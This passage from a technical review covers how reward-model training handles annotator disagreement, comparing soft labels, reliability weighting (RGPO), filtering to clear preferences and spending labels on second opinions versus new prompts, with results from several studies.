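| Single score, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

This is consistent with the calculation for a 3–2 vote. Separate labels reduce the best gap for a contested pair in the training data, but for a new pair the model must predict from the text alone whether people will disagree. Disagreement is also hard to express with a single score, because a small gap can mean either that people have little preference between the responses or that two groups strongly prefer different ones.

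Reward models that predicted a spread as well as a mean detected disagreement better, with no loss of accuracy. But an AUROC of 0.6 is too low for a developer to rely on when deciding which pairs need a second opinion.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes using several reward models, weighted so that the share of models preferring output A matches the share of people who prefer it. For a 3–2 vote, models with 60% of the total weight should prefer A. The researchers train the first model on the observed shares and each later one on the remaining error. Models with opposite preferences can then represent two camps, instead of one model having a weak preference. Label smoothing, by contrast, makes every label less certain by the same amount, even when the vote is unanimous. Each additional model requires another training run.

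### Weighting people and pairs

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces RGPO, a method meant to keep annotator disagreement from misleading the model. RGPO estimates each annotator's reliability with a version of the Dawid-Skene method that allows ties. It drops pairs whose most likely verdict is a tie and gives the remaining pairs more weight when reliable annotators agree. It then trains the language model directly on the preferences, with no separate reward model.

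The agreement measure, s, is 1 minus the entropy of the weighted vote in bits, so it is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. In its simplest form, the training weight is (tanh(s) + 1)/2. With five equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51. A 3–2 vote therefore counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues used 10,461 pairs from MultiPref and 11,824 from HelpSteer2. They added RGPO to three standard training methods, keeping the base models and training settings the same, and AI judges compared the resulting models with older GPT-4 models. For Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimization, RGPO raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 43.7% to 46.6%, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. But for Qwen2.5-7B with the same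 method and data, the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

The largest improvements came where ordinary training had badly hurt performance. On HelpSteer2, one method cut Llama's unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. RGPO raised it to 25.6%, still below the rate before training.

Without the reliability estimates, RGPO's weights did no better overall than the standard method, so they do not explain most of the gain. The estimates without the weights raised Llama's Arena-Hard result to 45.4%. They also raised the share of MultiPref pairs treated as ties from 12% to 29%, which left about 7,400 training pairs instead of 9,200. Removing the pairs about which annotators felt least confident gave a similar result, 45.2%. Much of RGPO's benefit on this benchmark may come from leaving out doubtful pairs, whether or not the reliability estimates are right.

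### Training only on clear preferences

Lin and colleagues' method consists entirely of filtering. They used Anthropic's 2022 dialogue data, which has only one label per pair and so doesn't show where annotators disagreed. They trained a first reward model, ranked the training pairs by the gap between the scores it gave the two responses, and trained a second reward model on the pairs with the largest gaps. They then used GPT-4 to judge how often the resulting language model's responses were better than the ones people had preferred in the dataset.

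| Base model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The random-subset control shows that having less data doesn't explain the gain. The researchers picked the best subset size for each model after seeing the results, so the reported figures are somewhat optimistic. Keeping too few pairs generally hurt, and the researchers suspect this was because the remaining preferences were too simple.

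To check that a small gap indicates doubt, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40% of pairs, and it matched the human labels less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest gaps, the figures were over 50% and 83%. This supports the filter, but the check used repeated judgements from GPT-4 rather than from people.

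An earlier experiment, *Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024), filtered by the consistency of whole rankings. GPT-4 ranked seven models' responses to 2,714 prompts in 62 languages, five times per prompt, with the responses in a new random order each time. Only 8.4% of the top responses came first in all five rankings, and 20.2% of the bottom ones came last in all five. Because GPT-4 was the only annotator, these figures measure its consistency with itself, not disagreement between people.

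Devine calculated Kendall's W for each prompt and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the best and worst responses by Borda count. Trained on all the prompts, the model averaged 7.71 out of 10 across six languages on MT-Bench, a chat test. It averaged 7.91 when trained on the half with the most consistent rankings, and 7.84 when trained on the most consistent quarter. Training on a random half gave lower scores than training on the most consistent half in every language.

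These differences are small, and another GPT-4 model graded the test, so the trained model may have learned to give the kind of answers GPT-4 rates highly. On a reading test scored without an AI judge, the model got 66.4% before this training. Afterwards it got 53.5% with all the prompts, 66.2% with three-quarters, 60.2% with half and 66.9% with a quarter, which shows no clear pattern.

The comparison also does not account for the extra rankings needed to find the consistent prompts. Ranking each of the 2,714 prompts five times took 13,570 rankings, enough to rank five times as many prompts once. Devine did not test whether that larger dataset would have produced a better model.

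### Second opinions or new prompts

By a rough calculation, spending extra labels on new prompts is better than repeating labels on the same prompt. If errors are random, the training value of a label that is right with probability a is approximately proportional to (2a − 1)². With the earlier figures of 84% for one annotator and 93% for a majority of three, the majority label is worth about 1.6 single labels but takes three labels to produce. Keeping the three labels separate avoids much of this loss, but they still cover only one prompt.

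*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) provides only indirect support, from the neighbouring field of search. With a fixed number of labels, a search model learned to rank the best result higher when the labels covered more queries and marked fewer relevant passages for each. The support is indirect because extra labels for the same query identify additional good passages rather than repeat a judgement.

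Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, used a reward model as the annotator and varied the quality and quantity of its labels separately. One set of runs kept 40,000 comparisons and varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. Another kept the annotator's quality fixed and varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000. The standard Bradley-Terry model did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. With more errors, its performance fell further than that of a simple classifier that predicts whether each response will win. Second opinions might therefore help a developer more if they use the standard model, since a majority vote of three could bring the error rate below 10%. Sun and colleagues did not test whether a fixed budget is better spent on improving labels or on collecting more comparisons.

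They did find that the choice of responses matters greatly. For each prompt, they scored ten responses and compared either the middle two or the best and the worst. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to improve the output at all. In their theoretical example, doubling the typical difference in quality between responses raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%, the same increase as making annotators twice as sensitive to differences. A developer can get more varied responses by sampling from different models, which costs less than hiring better annotators.

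Another option is to add more responses to each prompt. Wen and colleagues studied this for the test sets that developers use to compare reward models. For the same number of simulated pairwise judgements, using more responses per prompt made accuracy a better predictor of output quality when the reward model picked the best of several responses. The advantage faded quickly when there were few judgements, and there was little benefit for reinforcement learning. These results don't show that training data should follow the same design.

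New prompts also need usable labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a project in which fewer than 20 trained annotators made 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 per judgement. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the initial data barely improved the reward model, whereas 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The curation combined human checks with automatic selection, so the result shows that checking labels helps, but not whether having a second person judge every pair would help.

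For training, a sensible plan is to spend most of the budget on new prompts and collect second opinions on a random sample. The sample shows how noisy the labels are, and the developer can add more opinions if the error rate is high.

### Removing contested pairs or keeping them

The filtering experiments all found some improvement from training on clearer preferences. But AI judges graded most of the results, and they may give decisive models higher scores. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed, almost the same as the 73.1% where they agreed. A model that always follows the majority can score well on such a test while consistently displeasing a minority of users.

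Contested pairs are also concentrated in particular subjects. Zhang and colleagues used one of their models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Of these, 21 led to disputes over whether to comply or refuse, and another eight were ambiguous. If a developer removes such pairs, the reward model's scoring of refusals will depend on training data from other kinds of prompts. Filtering annotators carries a similar risk. In the harm ratings, removing the least consistent people changed 18.6% of majority verdicts.

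Keeping every pair can also train the reward model on annotators' mistakes. If only one of three colleagues notices that the court case cited in response A does not exist, a majority label trains the model to score A above B. A soft label of 0.67 does the same less strongly, with the loss lowest when A scores 0.69 higher than B. Removing the pair would discard the only evidence of the error, so the developer should correct the label instead.

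Developers can drop pairs that nobody can tell apart, but they should keep the votes when annotators want different things. Even if a product needs one policy on refusals, developers can use the original votes to estimate how many people are likely to object to it. They should keep contested pairs in the test data even if they remove them from the training data, because otherwise they won't see how the reward model scores them.

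### From crowd data to a small group

Most of the evidence on split votes comes from pools of annotators much larger than a small in-house group. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref used 227 annotators, and each pair of responses was judged by two people with a graduate degree in the subject and two ordinary crowdworkers. The dissenters change from pair to pair, so a reward model that combines information from similar pairs can learn roughly how opinion divides in this population.

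In a group of three annotators, the same person may dissent every time. If annotator 3 always prefers short answers and the other two prefer long ones, soft labels train the reward model as if a third of people preferred short answers, even though the evidence comes from one person, while majority labels remove that preference entirely.

Reliability estimates have a similar problem, because RGPO, like the original Dawid-Skene method, can mistake a careful dissenter for a careless annotator. It helps that each person in a small group judges many pairs, since RGPO's lowest reliability scores in MultiPref mostly belonged to people who had judged very few. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, though Huang and colleagues present their results on it as evidence about small groups. Its six "annotators" are positions in the list of judgements, and each position may combine the work of many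 people.

An in-house round is usually too small to train a reward model from scratch. If five colleagues each judge the same 60 prompts, their 300 judgements are better used to test an existing model. The developer can compare the model's average score gap between the two outputs on prompts where the colleagues voted 5–0 with its average gap where they voted 3–2. If the two averages are about equal, the size of the gap doesn't indicate how much these colleagues agree.
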